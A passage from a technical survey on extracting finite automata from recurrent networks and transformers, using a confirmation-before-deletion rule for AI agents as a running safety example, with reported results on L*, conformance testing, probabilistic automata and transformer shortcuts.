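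Agreement between the two automata doesn't prove that either matches the network, because both can be wrong in the same way. If the faulty guard's vectors for "c", "cc" and "ccc" share a region, this exploration never reaches "ccc" either. The hypothesis is in state C after both "c" and "cc", so no conflict arises, and the method accepts the correct deletion rule as a description of the guard, even though the guard breaks that rule. Muškardin notes more generally that a poor partition can leave counterexamples undetected.

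The danger is greatest at the start, when the whole space is a single region. With the two-state hypothesis for the deletion guard, the first conflict separates the vector for "d" from the vector for ε. If the vector for "c" stays on the same side as ε, the second automaton also has two states and agrees with the wrong hypothesis. The exploration doesn't continue from "c", so it never reaches "cd".

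Weiss and colleagues use two safeguards against stopping too early. The first split is much more aggressive than the later ones. It cuts the space along the ten coordinates in which the conflicting vectors differ most, creating up to 1,024 regions. The algorithm also tests each hypothesis on one word that the network accepts and one that it rejects.

In the longer version of their paper, published online in 2022, Weiss and colleagues tested the method without such safeguards. They used 180 networks trained on random small languages, divided into 18 groups by network type, network size and language size. In 17 of the 18 groups, the extracted automata averaged only about two states, although the target languages needed five or ten. Average agreement with the networks ranged from 54% to 75%. With the aggressive first split and up to 100 random test words before each acceptance, agreement ranged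 from 88% to 100%. The method's success therefore depends partly on these unproven heuristics.

### How well it worked

Weiss and colleagues first tried the method on the seven Tomita languages, using a separate GRU for each. A GRU is a gated recurrent network, similar to an LSTM but simpler. The method recovered the correct DFA from each network in under two seconds.

They then generated nine random languages over three letters, each with a smallest DFA of ten states, and trained GRUs with hidden sizes of 50, 100 and 500 on them. Extraction had a limit of 30 seconds. Eight of the nine extracted automata had 10 or 11 states, and the other had 155. On average, the automata agreed with their networks on at least 99.8% of random words at every length tested, up to 1,000 letters. The grid method had failed on networks of this kind even with a limit of 1,000 seconds.

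Across a larger set of 54 networks, which included LSTMs and some easier languages, the method stopped with an automaton for exactly the target language in 36 cases. In one other case it accepted a two-state automaton that matched the network poorly, although the target language needed five states. The method can therefore accept an automaton too early even with the aggressive first split.

In the 2022 experiments, extraction worked much better on networks that had learned their task well. In every group where the networks got perfect test scores, the automata also agreed with them perfectly, to the precision reported. The weakest group, 50-unit LSTMs trained on ten-state languages, averaged 91% accuracy on their task. Their automata had 68 states on average and agreed with the networks on 88% to 92% of words. L* cannot ignore irregularities in a network's answers, so every irregularity that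 a counterexample exposes adds states.

Larger automata also make L* itself the bottleneck. Weiss and colleagues extracted automata from imperfectly trained networks whose target languages had ten states and ten letters. Finding a counterexample took less than 1.5 seconds on average, but in every 1,000-second run, L* took at least 314 seconds to update a single hypothesis, because a large table needs a huge number of membership queries. When time ran out, the last hypothesis from L* was still more accurate than the automaton built from regions. This is probably because L* compares states by their answers to many different endings, while the regions depend only on the immediate answer and the next step.

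### Nested parentheses

L* can sometimes learn an automaton without using the network's internal states. Weiss and colleagues used it to recover all seven Tomita languages with random words as the only counterexamples, trying at most 1,000 words per equivalence query. This took about ten seconds per language, compared with less than one second with the partition.

The partition had a much clearer advantage with balanced parentheses. Weiss and colleagues tried it on the GRU and the LSTM where k-means had failed. These networks read 28 symbols, the two parentheses and the 26 letters. L* produced a series of automata, each correct up to some nesting depth, and needed a more deeply nested word to get to the next one.

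Such words are very rare in a uniform random sample. A random word of four symbols has a 1 in 614,656 chance of being "(())". Within the limit of 400 seconds, random sampling reached depth 2 with the GRU and depth 3 with the LSTM. The word that took the LSTM extraction to depth 3 had 24 symbols, most of them irrelevant letters, and took 231.5 seconds to find. The partition reached depth 8 with both networks. Each of its counterexamples up to that depth took less than fifteen seconds to find, and nearly all were pure nests such as "((()))".

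On the networks' training words, the automata from the partition agreed with both networks 99.98% of the time. The automata from random sampling agreed 87.12% of the time with the GRU and 94.19% with the LSTM. Even 87.12% would seem high for an automaton that handled nesting only to depth 2. An automaton can therefore agree with a network on most words and still fail completely on the ones that matter, which for a deletion guard might be the few in which a user confirms several times.

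### Sampling with a stated margin of error

The method in *Regular Inference on Artificial Neural Networks* (Mayr and Yovine, 2018) treats the network as a black box, so it requires only the ability to send inputs and see outputs. For each equivalence query, it draws random words and compares the network's outputs with those of the hypothesis. Any disagreement is a counterexample. If there is none and the sample is large enough, the hypothesis is probably approximately correct, meaning that, with confidence 1 − δ, it disagrees with the network on less than a fraction ε of words from the sampling distribution.

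This guarantee allows the automaton to miss rare faults. The faulty deletion guard breaks its rule on only one of the 243 five-letter words, "cccdd". If the sampler draws those words uniformly and ε is 5%, a DFA for the correct rule satisfies the guarantee, because it disagrees with the guard on only about 0.4% of them. A product check of that DFA against the rule would still miss the fault.

L* may also run forever. It is certain to stop only if the network's language is regular, and a recurrent network may have learned a language that no DFA can describe. Mayr therefore presents a version, Bounded-L*, in which the user limits the number of states and the length of membership queries. When the algorithm reaches a limit, it returns its latest hypothesis.

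An automaton returned in this way has usually failed its last random test, so the original guarantee no longer applies. Mayr shows how to calculate a weaker guarantee, with a larger ε or lower confidence, from the number of disagreements in that test. With many disagreements and a small sample, the calculation may give no useful guarantee.

Mayr tried the algorithm on LSTMs of very different quality. One had perfectly learned a simple language, which consists of the empty word and all words over a and b that end in a. In 100 runs with various values of ε and δ, the algorithm returned the correct automaton every time.

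Another LSTM had learned its task badly, disagreeing with the target automaton on 43% of test words. Mayr ran the algorithm on it 20 times, with ε and δ both at 5% and a limit of ten states. Every run hit the limit, and the resulting automata had 11 to 13 states because the algorithm checks the limit only after building a hypothesis. Even so, they disagreed with the network on less than 5% of test words, so they described its flawed behaviour fairly accurately.

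But the 20 runs produced six different automata from the same network, because each run drew different random words. A safety rule could hold for one of them and fail for another. Anyone using this method for a safety check should therefore repeat the extraction and check every automaton it produces.

### Tests aimed at the hypothesis

Muškardin and co-workers choose their tests using the structure of the hypothesis, which uniform random words ignore. This technique, called model-guided conformance testing, comes from software engineering. Like sampling, it treats the network as a black box.

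A typical test of this kind consists of an access word that leads to a particular state of the hypothesis, a few freely chosen symbols, and an ending that checks which state the network seems to have reached. Suppose the current hypothesis handles parentheses correctly to depth 5. Five opening parentheses lead to its deepest state, and five closing ones distinguish that state from all the others. If the free symbols between them happen to be "()", the whole word is balanced at depth 6 and refutes the hypothesis. Once the tester has picked that state and ending, it has a one in 784 chance of guessing the two remaining symbols from an alphabet of 28, whereas a uniform sampler would have to guess all twelve.

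Conformance testing can prove equivalence if the size of the correct automaton has a known limit. If that automaton has at most k more states than the hypothesis, it is enough to test every string made of an access word, a middle part of up to k + 1 symbols, and an ending that separates states. With an alphabet of 28 symbols and k = 5, there are about 480 million middle parts of length six alone. For a trained network, k is usually unknown too, so in practice testers try only a selection of these strings, and the result is again evidence rather than proof.

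Guided tests refuted automata that the white-box method of Weiss and colleagues had returned. The code repository for this work, *Extracting FSM From RNNs*, includes a demonstration of this and lists nine words over parentheses and letters that refute a model extracted with either the white-box method or Bounded-L*. Each word took at most 0.14 seconds to find. Some are very simple, such as "()()()", and the automaton learned with guided tests classified all nine correctly.

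The list does not separate the two rival methods or give the reason each extraction stopped. The white-box method can stop because its two automata agree or because time ran out, and it accepts the hypothesis only when they agree. So the refutations show that the method can return wrong automata, but the list alone doesn't show how often it had declared them correct.

The two approaches can also complement each other. A partition of hidden vectors can lead the search to unusual behaviour that a tester would not think of, and guided tests can expose a mistake that the partition and the hypothesis share. A user can run several searches on the same hypothesis and accept it only if none of them finds a counterexample.

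Guided testing also needs no hidden state. Muškardin, Tappler and Aichernig (2023) applied it to transformers as well as recurrent networks, and won first place in TAYSIR, a competition on extracting simple models from both. They used L* and another active learning algorithm, KV, which produces the same final automaton if testing finds every counterexample. L* takes fewer rounds and depends less on testing. KV needs about as many rounds as the automaton has states, but this makes it easy to stop early when no finite automaton fits the network's behaviour.

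## How are automata extracted from transformers?

Transformers, the networks behind today's large language models, turn each symbol into a vector and pass the vectors through a fixed stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets every position collect information from other positions, usually the earlier ones. After each new symbol, the transformer computes its answer from the whole word so far, without a hidden state carried over from the previous symbol. Software usually stores intermediate results to save time, but this store grows with every symbol, unlike the fixed-size vector of a recurrent network.

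Methods that use the network's internal values therefore need a substitute for the hidden vector. The natural choice is the vector that the transformer computes just before its output layer, because it reflects all the input so far and the output depends only on it.

Unlike a recurrent state, this vector does not determine how the network will process later letters. Two words could produce the same final vector in a transformer but different outputs after the same letter is added to each, because the transformer also attends to the earlier letters. The vector can suggest possible states, but only the network's outputs on extensions of two words can show whether those words are equivalent.

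### Imitating the transformer with a recurrent network

Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024) dealt with the missing state by adding a second network in *Automata Extraction from Transformers*. They trained BERT, a transformer that reads a whole sequence and classifies it, on regular languages, and then trained a recurrent network to imitate it. They extracted a DFA from the recurrent network with the method of Weiss and colleagues, which combines L* with a partition of hidden vectors.

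The imitator was trained to match the transformer's answer on each word and to end the word with a hidden vector close to the transformer's final vector. It also reused the transformer's output layer.

They justify this detour by arguing that a transformer processes all symbols at once, so it has no transition from one vector to the next for an automaton to copy. The same symbol also starts with a different vector at each position in the word, which adds a further difficulty. When they left out the second training goal, agreement between the final automaton and the transformer fell from 97.3% to 92.6% on the third Tomita language, and from 76.0% to 51.0% on the sixth.

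When the transformer had learned a language perfectly, the automaton agreed with it on every test word. On parity, the transformer had learned nothing useful and matched the true rule on 50.1% of words. The imitator agreed with the transformer on 49.9%, yet the automaton extracted from the imitator agreed with the transformer on 99.6%. If these figures come from the same words, the automaton and the imitator agreed only about half the time. The transformer may have given almost every word the same answer, which a one-state automaton can match. In that case, the high agreement would be weak evidence that the extraction method works.

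For other languages that the transformer failed to learn, the automata had around 30 states, although the correct ones had fewer than ten. Zhang, Wei and Sun read this as a sign that the transformer had memorised sequences. But for languages such as binary numbers divisible by 3 or 5, the automata agreed with the transformer on only 69% to 72% of words, so some of the states may instead reflect errors in imitating the transformer.

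### Questioning the transformer directly

Adriaensen and Maene (2024), in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, object that an automaton extracted from the imitator is aligned with the imitator rather than the transformer. They also consider the imitator redundant, because a transformer that recognises a regular language must already work out, from the whole word, which state an automaton would have reached. They therefore apply the method of Weiss and colleagues to the transformer's final vectors.

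In the direct method, L* queries the transformer, so every counterexample is something the transformer really does. When an imitator answers the queries instead, a mistake in the imitation can become a state of the automaton. The test of the second training goal doesn't address this problem, because it compares two ways of training an imitator and leaves out direct extraction. The choice of imitator also affected agreement with BERT, which on the third Tomita language was 97% with a simple recurrent network, 95% with a GRU and 93% with an LSTM. Neither paper compares the two methods on the same transformers, but the direct method is the better starting point for a safety check because it avoids errors introduced by the imitator.

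Adriaensen and Maene extract Moore machines because researchers train transformers on different tasks. A network may have to output the automaton's current state, whether the word is valid, or the symbols that could come next. Each task puts different labels on the states of the same machine. To extract these machines, L* only has to store the labels in its table instead of 1s and 0s.

The transformers had one layer and used vectors of 16 numbers. Three networks were trained for each language, each on 10,000 sequences of length 32, and tested on 1,000 sequences of length 100. Extraction was limited to 30 seconds. The main task was to name the current state after every symbol, and accuracy was measured over the last ten positions. In a second experiment, the networks were trained only on valid words.

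| Language | Network's accuracy | Machine's agreement with network | Runs that recovered the target | Network's accuracy after training on valid words only | Machine's agreement with that network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (starts with 1) | 65.0% | 65.0% | 2 of 3 | 41.7% | 100% |
| Ones (contains only 1s) | 100% | 100% | 3 of 3 | 0% | 100% |
| Grid, 2 squares | 100% | 100% | 3 of 3 | 100% | 100% |
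| Grid, 3 squares | 95.0% | 95.0% | 3 of 3 | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| Balanced, depth 1 | 99.6% | 99.6% | 3 of 3 | 0% | 100% |
| Balanced, depth 2 | 100% | 100% | 3 of 3 | 0% | 62.1% |
| Parity (odd number of 1s) | 45.8% | 49.6% | 2 of 3 | 47.1% | 51.7% |

In the grid languages, the two symbols mean a step left or right along a row of squares, and a step past the edge has no effect. In the balanced languages, 0 opens a bracket and 1 closes it.

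Extraction recovered the target machine in 17 of 18 runs for the six languages other than parity. The parity networks were right for about the first 17 symbols on average and did no better than chance near the end of the long test words. Yet two of the three extractions returned the correct parity machine, each in under a quarter of a second. The search began with short words, on which the networks were right, and stopped before it reached their errors.

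Adriaensen and Maene conclude that their method finds the correct automaton whenever the transformer has learned the language, and their results support this. A safety check must also warn when the transformer has not learned the rule. A deletion guard that followed its rule for 17 events and then guessed could still produce the correct three-state automaton and pass the product check.

### The missing rejecting state

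Training only on valid words made the networks worse on the four languages where a broken rule leads to a rejecting state that the word can never leave, like state V of the deletion rule. It did not make them worse on the grid languages and parity, which have no such state. A transformer learns from every prefix of a training word, so its training may include many words that are not yet valid. But no prefix of a valid word enters a permanent rejecting state, so the networks had no examples of one.

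The machines extracted for First, Ones and balanced words of depth 1 were the target machines without that state. For Ones, this leaves a single state, so the machine gives every word the same answer. Extraction worked as a safety check here, because the diagram shows at once that the network cannot reject, a fault that a test on valid words alone would have missed. A deletion guard trained only on logs of well-behaved sessions could have the same fault.

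The zeros in the table also show a weakness in the accuracy measure. A network that never predicts the rejecting state can score 0% only if that state is the right answer at every position tested. For three of the languages, the last ten positions therefore tested little except whether the network detected that a word was already invalid. This explains how the networks for balanced words of depth 2 could score 100% in the main experiment while making their first mistake after about 45 symbols on average.

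Another common measure, sequence accuracy, can be perfect for a network that has learned the wrong language. The network lists the valid next symbols after each prefix. A word counts as accepted if every symbol in it was on the list at that point and the final list allows the word to end. A word is rejected at its first forbidden symbol, so later predictions don't affect the score.

One example is the language of balanced words of depth 1, which repeat "01". A grid machine with two squares can list 0 as valid on the left square and 1 as valid on the right. On "001", it correctly lists the second 0 as invalid, but it then stays on the right square, moves left on the 1 and processes the rest of the word as if the second 0 had not occurred. Its sequence accuracy is perfect, although the correct machine would allow nothing after the second 0. This difference would matter for a monitor that has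 to remember that a violation took place, though it might not matter for a guard that blocks a forbidden deletion and continues.

### Shortcuts instead of steps

A transformer can compute the right state without computing the earlier states in order. Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026) point out in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* that if each state is computed from the one before, each must be in a higher layer than the last, and the network eventually runs out of layers. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, studied solutions that avoid this, which they call shortcuts. A shortcut gives the same answers as an automaton on words of a given length, but uses far fewer layers than the word has symbols.

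One kind of shortcut combines symbols without first computing the state. Each letter of the deletion rule is a function on the three states. The letter c sends U to C and leaves C and V alone, while d sends C to U and sends U and V to V. Doing c and then d therefore sends U and C to U and leaves V alone. A transformer can combine neighbouring letters in one layer, combine the pairs in the next, and so on, so a word of 100 letters needs only seven layers. Liu and colleagues proved that this works for every finite automaton, and that many automata have shortcuts whose depth doesn't grow with the length of the word.

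A transformer can compute parity with just one layer, which counts the 1s by averaging over all positions and then converts the count to odd or even. The conversion may work only for counts that occurred in training. Liu and colleagues trained transformers on 19 automata with sequences of 100 symbols, and the best networks were more than 99% accurate on new sequences of that kind. When the researchers changed the proportion of 1s in the parity task or made the sequences longer, the transformers' accuracy fell, while an LSTM remained 100% accurate.

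Parity is also hard for transformers to learn, although some can express it. Lin and Barcelo (2025), in *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers*, attribute this to parity's sensitivity to its input. Changing any one letter changes the parity of the word, and training tends to steer transformers away from such sensitive functions.

Language models also use shortcuts. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained GPT-2 and Pythia models to track three or five objects through up to 100 rearrangements. They looked for the state in each layer and replaced internal vectors to see which ones affected the answer. The models either combined rearrangements in growing groups, as described above, or first computed whether the number of swaps was odd or even and then combined rearrangements to find the rest of the state. The researchers found no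 evidence of step-by-step simulation. The order of the training data alone could determine which method a model learned. Both methods were accurate up to about the training length and then failed abruptly, though the odd-even method generally failed sooner.

How soon tracking fails also depends on the rule. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts tasks into four tiers by how a program may change its variables. In the easiest tier, a variable keeps its first value. In the second, new values overwrite old ones. In the third, the new value depends on the old one, as in x = x + 5. In the fourth, variables can also swap values. Parity belongs to the third tier and the deletion rule to the second, because a c or a permitted d overwrites the record of whether a confirmation is pending.

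Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash all did well on the first two tiers. On the other two, they fell to chance once the input reached a length between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. This is encouraging for rules like the deletion rule, though a model with a good average score can still make rare errors.

### State in written reasoning

A model can avoid running out of layers by writing down each state as it goes. The state becomes part of the input, so the next step can start from the bottom layer. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) explains that a single layer is then enough, because attention fetches the latest state and the next symbol, and the rest of the layer looks up the new state.

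In *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025) studied small GPT-2-style models that tracked tasks with 60 states and wrote down the state after each symbol. In the last layers, histories that led to the same state activated nearly the same neurons, while histories that led to different states activated different ones. The average score on both measures was close to the maximum of 1.

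They also changed the written states to see which ones the model used. Errors in earlier states barely affected accuracy, but an error in the latest one cut it to 1.7%. The model was therefore computing each state from the previous written state and the next symbol, as an automaton does. After training on examples with such errors, the model recovered the correct state 89.6% of the time, apparently by using internal information from the previous step. This made it more robust, but the written state no longer determined the next one.

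Extraction is easier when a transformer writes out its states, because a tester can try every combination of state and symbol. With 60 states and 60 symbols, there are 3,600 combinations. But the transitions also depended on sequence length. Models trained on sequences of up to 20 symbols scored 99% at length 20, 24% at length 24 and zero at length 30, while an LSTM scored 100% at all three lengths. A transition table that was correct at step 10 could therefore be wrong at step 30.

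Ordinary written reasoning is also much less orderly than a list of states. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of how language models reason, describes experiments in which models solved complex problems after writing only filler such as dots. In such cases the text doesn't record the model's state, so an automaton built from it would describe the text rather than how the model reached its decision.

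### Is there an automaton to find?

Lin and Barcelo describe idealised transformers whose attention picks out a single earlier position and which get no other information about position. An algorithm can convert any of these transformers into a finite automaton for exactly the same language, and some of them follow the deletion rule exactly. Real transformers spread their attention over many positions, which lets them compare counts. For example, they can accept words with more a's than b's, which no DFA can do for words of every length.

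Under other idealisations, transformers cannot express the deletion rule at all. Li and Cotterell (2025), in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Fixed-Precision Transformer Language Models*, proved that transformers that spread their attention, but have limited numerical precision and no position information, can express only rules built from statements about what happened at some earlier point. Such statements cannot capture the deletion rule, which requires a confirmation since the last deletion. On some word, a guard of this kind must therefore allow a forbidden deletion or refuse a permitted one, however well it does in tests. Position information or different arithmetic can remove this limit, so the result matters for how a guard is designed but does not apply to all transformers.

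Recurrent layers are another way to address the problem. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* also covers Gated DeltaNet, an architecture that carries a fixed-size state from symbol to symbol. On the first three tiers, these networks trained on up to 256 updates and stayed accurate at 64,000 updates, while transformers failed beyond their training range. Hybrids of the two did nearly as well as the recurrent networks. However, a hybrid language model with 7 billion parameters and no special training reached only about 90% on the second tier, so recurrent layers alone don't guarantee that a model learns the rule.

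An automaton extracted from a transformer that has learned a shortcut may describe the transformer correctly only up to a certain input length. A loop in a DFA describes behaviour on words of every length. In the parity networks of van Rossem and Saxe, such a loop corresponded to merged hidden states, but a shortcut contains no such loop. If tests show that a transformer agrees with its automaton on sessions of up to 200 events, they don't support the claim that the two agree on longer sessions.

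## How are probabilities, nesting and numeric comparisons captured?

A DFA accepts or rejects each input, has a fixed number of states and reads symbols from a finite alphabet. This is often not enough to describe a network, because a language model outputs probabilities, an agent's tasks can contain subtasks to any depth, and a spending limit can be any number. Researchers have extended DFAs to handle these cases and extracted the extended automata from networks, but the extensions change what a checker can still decide.

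### States that carry probabilities

A probabilistic deterministic finite automaton (PDFA) moves between states as a DFA does. Each state also holds a probability for every possible next symbol and for the end of the word. Multiplying these probabilities along a word's path gives the probability of the word.

Suppose a model generates the events of the deletion example instead of judging them, and the automaton extracted from it has these two states:

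| State | c (confirm) | d (delete) | o (other) | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U (unconfirmed) | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.10 |
| C (confirmed) | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

The letters move the automaton between U and C as in the deletion rule, and a d from U breaks the rule. A yes-or-no check would report only that a violation is possible. The probabilities also show how often to expect one. Let u be the chance that a session now in U will contain a violation before it ends, and v the same chance for a session now in C. Then

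u = 0.01 + 0.69u + 0.20v and v = 0.50u + 0.40v.

The solution is u ≈ 0.07, so a 1% risk at each unconfirmed step adds up to a risk of about 7% per session. For any PDFA and any rule that a DFA can express, a checker can build the product of the two and solve equations like these, one for each reachable pair of states.

### Learning within a tolerance

*Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2019) adapted L* to extract PDFAs from recurrent language models. The observation table still has prefixes as rows and suffixes as columns, but each cell now contains the probability of the suffix's last symbol, given everything before it. Whole-word probabilities would be much less useful, because nearly all long words have probabilities close to zero and would look alike.

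A recurrent network can produce slightly different probabilities after every history, so a learner that required exact equality might never stop adding states. The algorithm therefore treats two rows as equal if no entry differs by more than a tolerance t.

Equality of this kind is not transitive. With a tolerance of 0.05, a probability of 0.50 matches 0.55, and 0.55 matches 0.60, but 0.50 does not match 0.60. In ordinary L*, equal rows form groups automatically, and each group becomes a state. Here the algorithm has to choose whether 0.55 belongs with 0.50 or with 0.60. It does this in four steps:

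1. Group the rows roughly by similarity.
2. Split any group from which the same letter leads to more than one group.
3. Split the groups further until every two rows in a group are within the tolerance of each other.
4. Repeat step 2, because step 3 may have separated rows that other groups lead to.

Step 4 cannot undo step 3, because removing rows from a group never increases the distance between the remaining rows. Each resulting state's probabilities are averages over its rows, with more likely prefixes given more weight.

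To answer an equivalence query, the algorithm samples words from the network and the hypothesis (up to 500 in the experiments) and looks for a prefix after which the two models' next-symbol probabilities differ by more than the tolerance t. If the user stops the extraction early, the automaton is still within t of the network on every prefix in the table.

The tolerance is an absolute difference, which is a problem for rare events. If the two-state automaton above is accurate only to within 0.05, the network's probability of deleting in U could be anything from 0 to 0.06. The risk per session could then be anything from 0 to 31%, assuming the probability of o makes up the difference and everything else stays the same. The automaton may therefore summarise the network's ordinary behaviour well but give almost no information about the risk of a violation.

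A second setting has a similar effect. In most of their larger experiments, Weiss and colleagues did not add a prefix to the table if its last symbol had a probability below 0.01. Networks seldom assign a probability of exactly zero, and exploring what follows a nearly impossible symbol can produce many "junk" states. Someone who wants a compact model of a language can safely ignore these states, but someone checking for safety can't, because the algorithm would not follow an unconfirmed deletion that had a probability of 0.5%.

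### From small machines to natural data

Weiss and colleagues tested the method on two-layer LSTMs. Seven had learned probabilistic versions of the Tomita languages, and the method recovered an automaton with the same structure as the original from each in about a minute. It did equally well on three languages with four, five and nine states that require memory of events arbitrarily far back.

Ten further networks had learned languages from SPiCe, a competition in predicting the next symbol of a sequence. Its datasets include synthetic languages and data from natural language, software and biology. The table compares three kinds of extracted model on some of these networks. The percentages show how often the model's most likely next symbol differed from the network's. An n-gram model predicts each symbol using only the last few symbols. A spectral model is a weighted automaton, a type of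 model explained in the next part.

| Language the network had learned | States in the PDFA | PDFA disagreement | Spectral disagreement | n-gram disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle of nine states | 9 | 0% | 0% | 12.9% |
| Parity of 0s and of 1s | 4 | 0% | 0% | 18.9% |
| SPiCe 2 (synthetic) | 962 | 8.0% | 26.3% | 27.8% |
| SPiCe 4 | 4,999 | 30.1% | 45.3% | 9.9% |
| SPiCe 9 | 4,992 | 50.3% | 30.3% | 12.3% |
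| SPiCe 14 | 4,999 | 44.2% | 53.1% | 7.9% |

Although the PDFAs for the six harder SPiCe languages had nearly reached the limit of 5,000 prefixes, they disagreed with their networks 30% to 65% of the time. The n-gram models disagreed only 8% to 44% of the time. Their five million sampled words gave them an advantage, but their success also suggests that these networks relied mainly on recent symbols.

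However, an n-gram model cannot replace a PDFA in a safety check. Even if it predicts the network's usual next symbol well, it cannot represent the deletion rule, because it uses only the last few symbols and the most recent confirmation may be further back.

The result for SPiCe 1 depended heavily on the settings. With a tolerance of 0.1, the algorithm accepted a single-state automaton, which makes the same prediction whatever came before and disagreed with the network 37.6% of the time. With a tolerance of 0.05 and no lower limit on probabilities, it found 152 states, and the disagreement fell to 9.3%. Weiss and colleagues advise starting with a large tolerance and reducing it if the algorithm accepts a hypothesis too quickly.

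### Weighted automata from matrices

Spectral extraction doesn't look for separate states, so it doesn't need to group rows. It fills a large matrix with the probabilities that the network gives to words, using prefixes as rows and suffixes as columns. It then reduces the matrix to k dimensions with a singular value decomposition, a standard way of approximating a matrix in fewer dimensions. The result is a weighted automaton, which keeps a vector of k numbers and multiplies it by a different matrix for each symbol. A final multiplication turns the vector into the word's value.

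This is quick to compute and sometimes more accurate than a PDFA, as on SPiCe 9. But the values may not be valid probabilities, even when the network's outputs are. The result can also be much larger than necessary. For the parity language in the table, the best spectral model had 44 dimensions, compared with four states for the PDFA.

Weighted automata are also much harder to check. A PDFA is always in one of finitely many states, so a checker can list every pair of states in the product, but a weighted automaton may reach infinitely many vectors. No algorithm can decide, for every weighted automaton, whether some word has a value above a given threshold. A PDFA with slightly worse predictions may therefore be more useful for checking a rule than a spectral model with better ones.

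### Intervals instead of a tolerance

*Towards Efficient Active Learning of PDFA* (Mayr, Yovine and colleagues, 2022) replaces the tolerance with fixed intervals. It divides the range from 0 to 1 into κ equal parts and treats two sets of probabilities as equal if, for every symbol, both probabilities fall in the same part. If one set matches a second and the second matches a third, the first now always matches the third. However, matching is somewhat arbitrary at the borders between intervals. With ten intervals, 0.500 and 0.599 match, but 0.599 and 0.600 do not.

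The Myhill–Nerode idea applies here too. Two histories are equivalent if, after any string of letters is added to both, their next-symbol probabilities fall in the same intervals. Adding the same letter to two equivalent histories leaves them equivalent, which makes this relation a congruence. Carrasco, Mayr and Yovine (2024), in *Congruence-Based Learning of Probabilistic Deterministic Finite Automata*, proved that a PDFA can match a language model in this sense if and only if the number of equivalence classes is finite. In that case, a version of L* with perfect equivalence queries always finishes and finds the smallest such automaton, without any clustering.

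They also constructed a language model on which the grouping method fails. Its only letter is a. After each a, it continues with probability 0.4 if the number of letters so far is in the sequence 1, 2, 4, 7, 11 and so on, where each gap is longer than the last, and with probability 0.6 otherwise. An automaton with one state and a constant probability of 0.5 is always off by 0.1, which is within a tolerance of 0.15. But the grouping method can't put any two histories whose lengths are in the sequence into the same group. After some number of further letters, one history's length will be in the sequence and the other's won't, so their probabilities will differ by 0.2, which exceeds the tolerance. The method therefore needs infinitely many groups.

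Intervals do not always solve this. Three intervals put 0.4 and 0.6 in the middle one, giving a single state, but guarantee agreement only to within a third. Seven intervals would guarantee the tolerance of 0.15, but they separate 0.4 from 0.6, and the number of classes becomes infinite again. Intervals do have the advantage of defining exactly what the algorithm has to find, though a finite answer may still not exist.

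The algorithm also works with other ways of comparing probabilities. It can treat two states as equal if they have the same most likely symbols, or if they assign non-zero probability to the same symbols. A developer could therefore choose a comparison that fits the rule. In the deletion example, the intervals for c and o could be wide, while those for d could have a boundary at 0.0001. The automaton would then separate a state where deletion almost never happens from one where it happens 1% of the time.

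Mayr and colleagues also sped up learning by replacing the observation table with a tree in which each branching point holds an ending. To find the state for a new history, the algorithm checks only the endings on one path through the tree instead of filling in a whole row. On randomly generated automata, this was orders of magnitude faster than a clustering method similar to that of Weiss and colleagues. In those tests the target was a PDFA, so the algorithm could compare it with the hypothesis exactly, which is impossible with a network.

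### Language models with a restricted vocabulary

A large language model has tens of thousands of tokens, the pieces of text it reads and writes, so extracting an automaton over all of them is rarely practical. In *Analyzing Constrained LLM Through PDFA-Learning*, Carrasco, Mayr and colleagues (2024) extracted automata from GPT-2 while using a second automaton, the guide, to restrict what GPT-2 could write. At each step, the guide lists the permitted symbols. The others get a probability of zero, and the remaining probabilities are scaled up to add to 1. A sampling rule can restrict the choice further, for example to the two most likely symbols.

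These restrictions make many words impossible. The Omit-Zero algorithm puts all such words in one class and does not query the model about them. On random automata with 1,000 states, it was about 24 times faster than the standard version and about three times faster than a version that filtered out impossible words only when answering queries.

Restricting which symbols a model can produce can have side effects, which an automaton makes easy to see. In one small example, the model writes a first letter and then continues until it produces the end symbol. Keeping only the two most likely symbols removes the end symbol from one state. The model enters this state 70% of the time, and its text then never ends.

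In an experiment on bias, GPT-2 had to complete "The man was trained in" and "The woman was trained in" with one of ten subjects. The extracted automaton gave the two likeliest subjects for each sentence:

| Sentence | With a space before each word | Without the space |
|---|---|---|
| The man was trained in | medicine 57%, engineering 43% | art 72%, maths 28% |
| The woman was trained in | medicine 65%, business 35% | art 80%, engineering 20% |

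The space matters because it changes how the software divides words into tokens. "Medicine" is a single token with the space but three tokens without it, in which case its probability is the product of theirs. This formatting choice therefore changed the answer more than replacing "man" with "woman" did. The same would apply to a safety check in which the letter d stood for a delete command, since the model may give different probabilities to different spellings of that command.

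The percentages also leave out the other eight subjects, because only the top two could be chosen. If a deployed agent samples from all its possible actions, an automaton extracted under a top-two rule won't include an unconfirmed deletion that ranks third.

A further experiment tested whether the automaton could stand in for the model. GPT-2 and the extracted automaton each generated 10,000 decimal numbers between 0 and 1. When the guide allowed only the ten single digits, three statistical tests found no significant difference between the two sets. When it allowed all 994 of GPT-2's numeric tokens, the first digits still matched well, but finer tests found clear differences. The larger alphabet reduced fidelity even though the extraction's time limit was raised from 30 to 300 seconds.

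### A network with its own stack

A finite automaton cannot track nesting of unlimited depth, but a pushdown automaton can because it also has a stack, a memory in which only the top item is accessible. To recognise balanced parentheses, it pushes an item for every opening parenthesis and pops one for every closing parenthesis. It accepts if the stack is empty at the end and it never tried to pop from an empty stack.

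In *The Neural Network Pushdown Automaton*, Sun, Giles and colleagues (1993) built a recurrent network with an external stack. At each step, the network receives the input symbol, its own previous state and the top of the stack. It computes a new state and a number between −1 and 1, positive for push and negative for pop.

The stack is continuous because gradient training needs actions it can adjust gradually. An output of 0.6 pushes the current symbol onto the stack with length 0.6, and an output of −0.86 removes a total length of 0.86 from the top. A string counts as valid if the network ends in the right state with a nearly empty stack.

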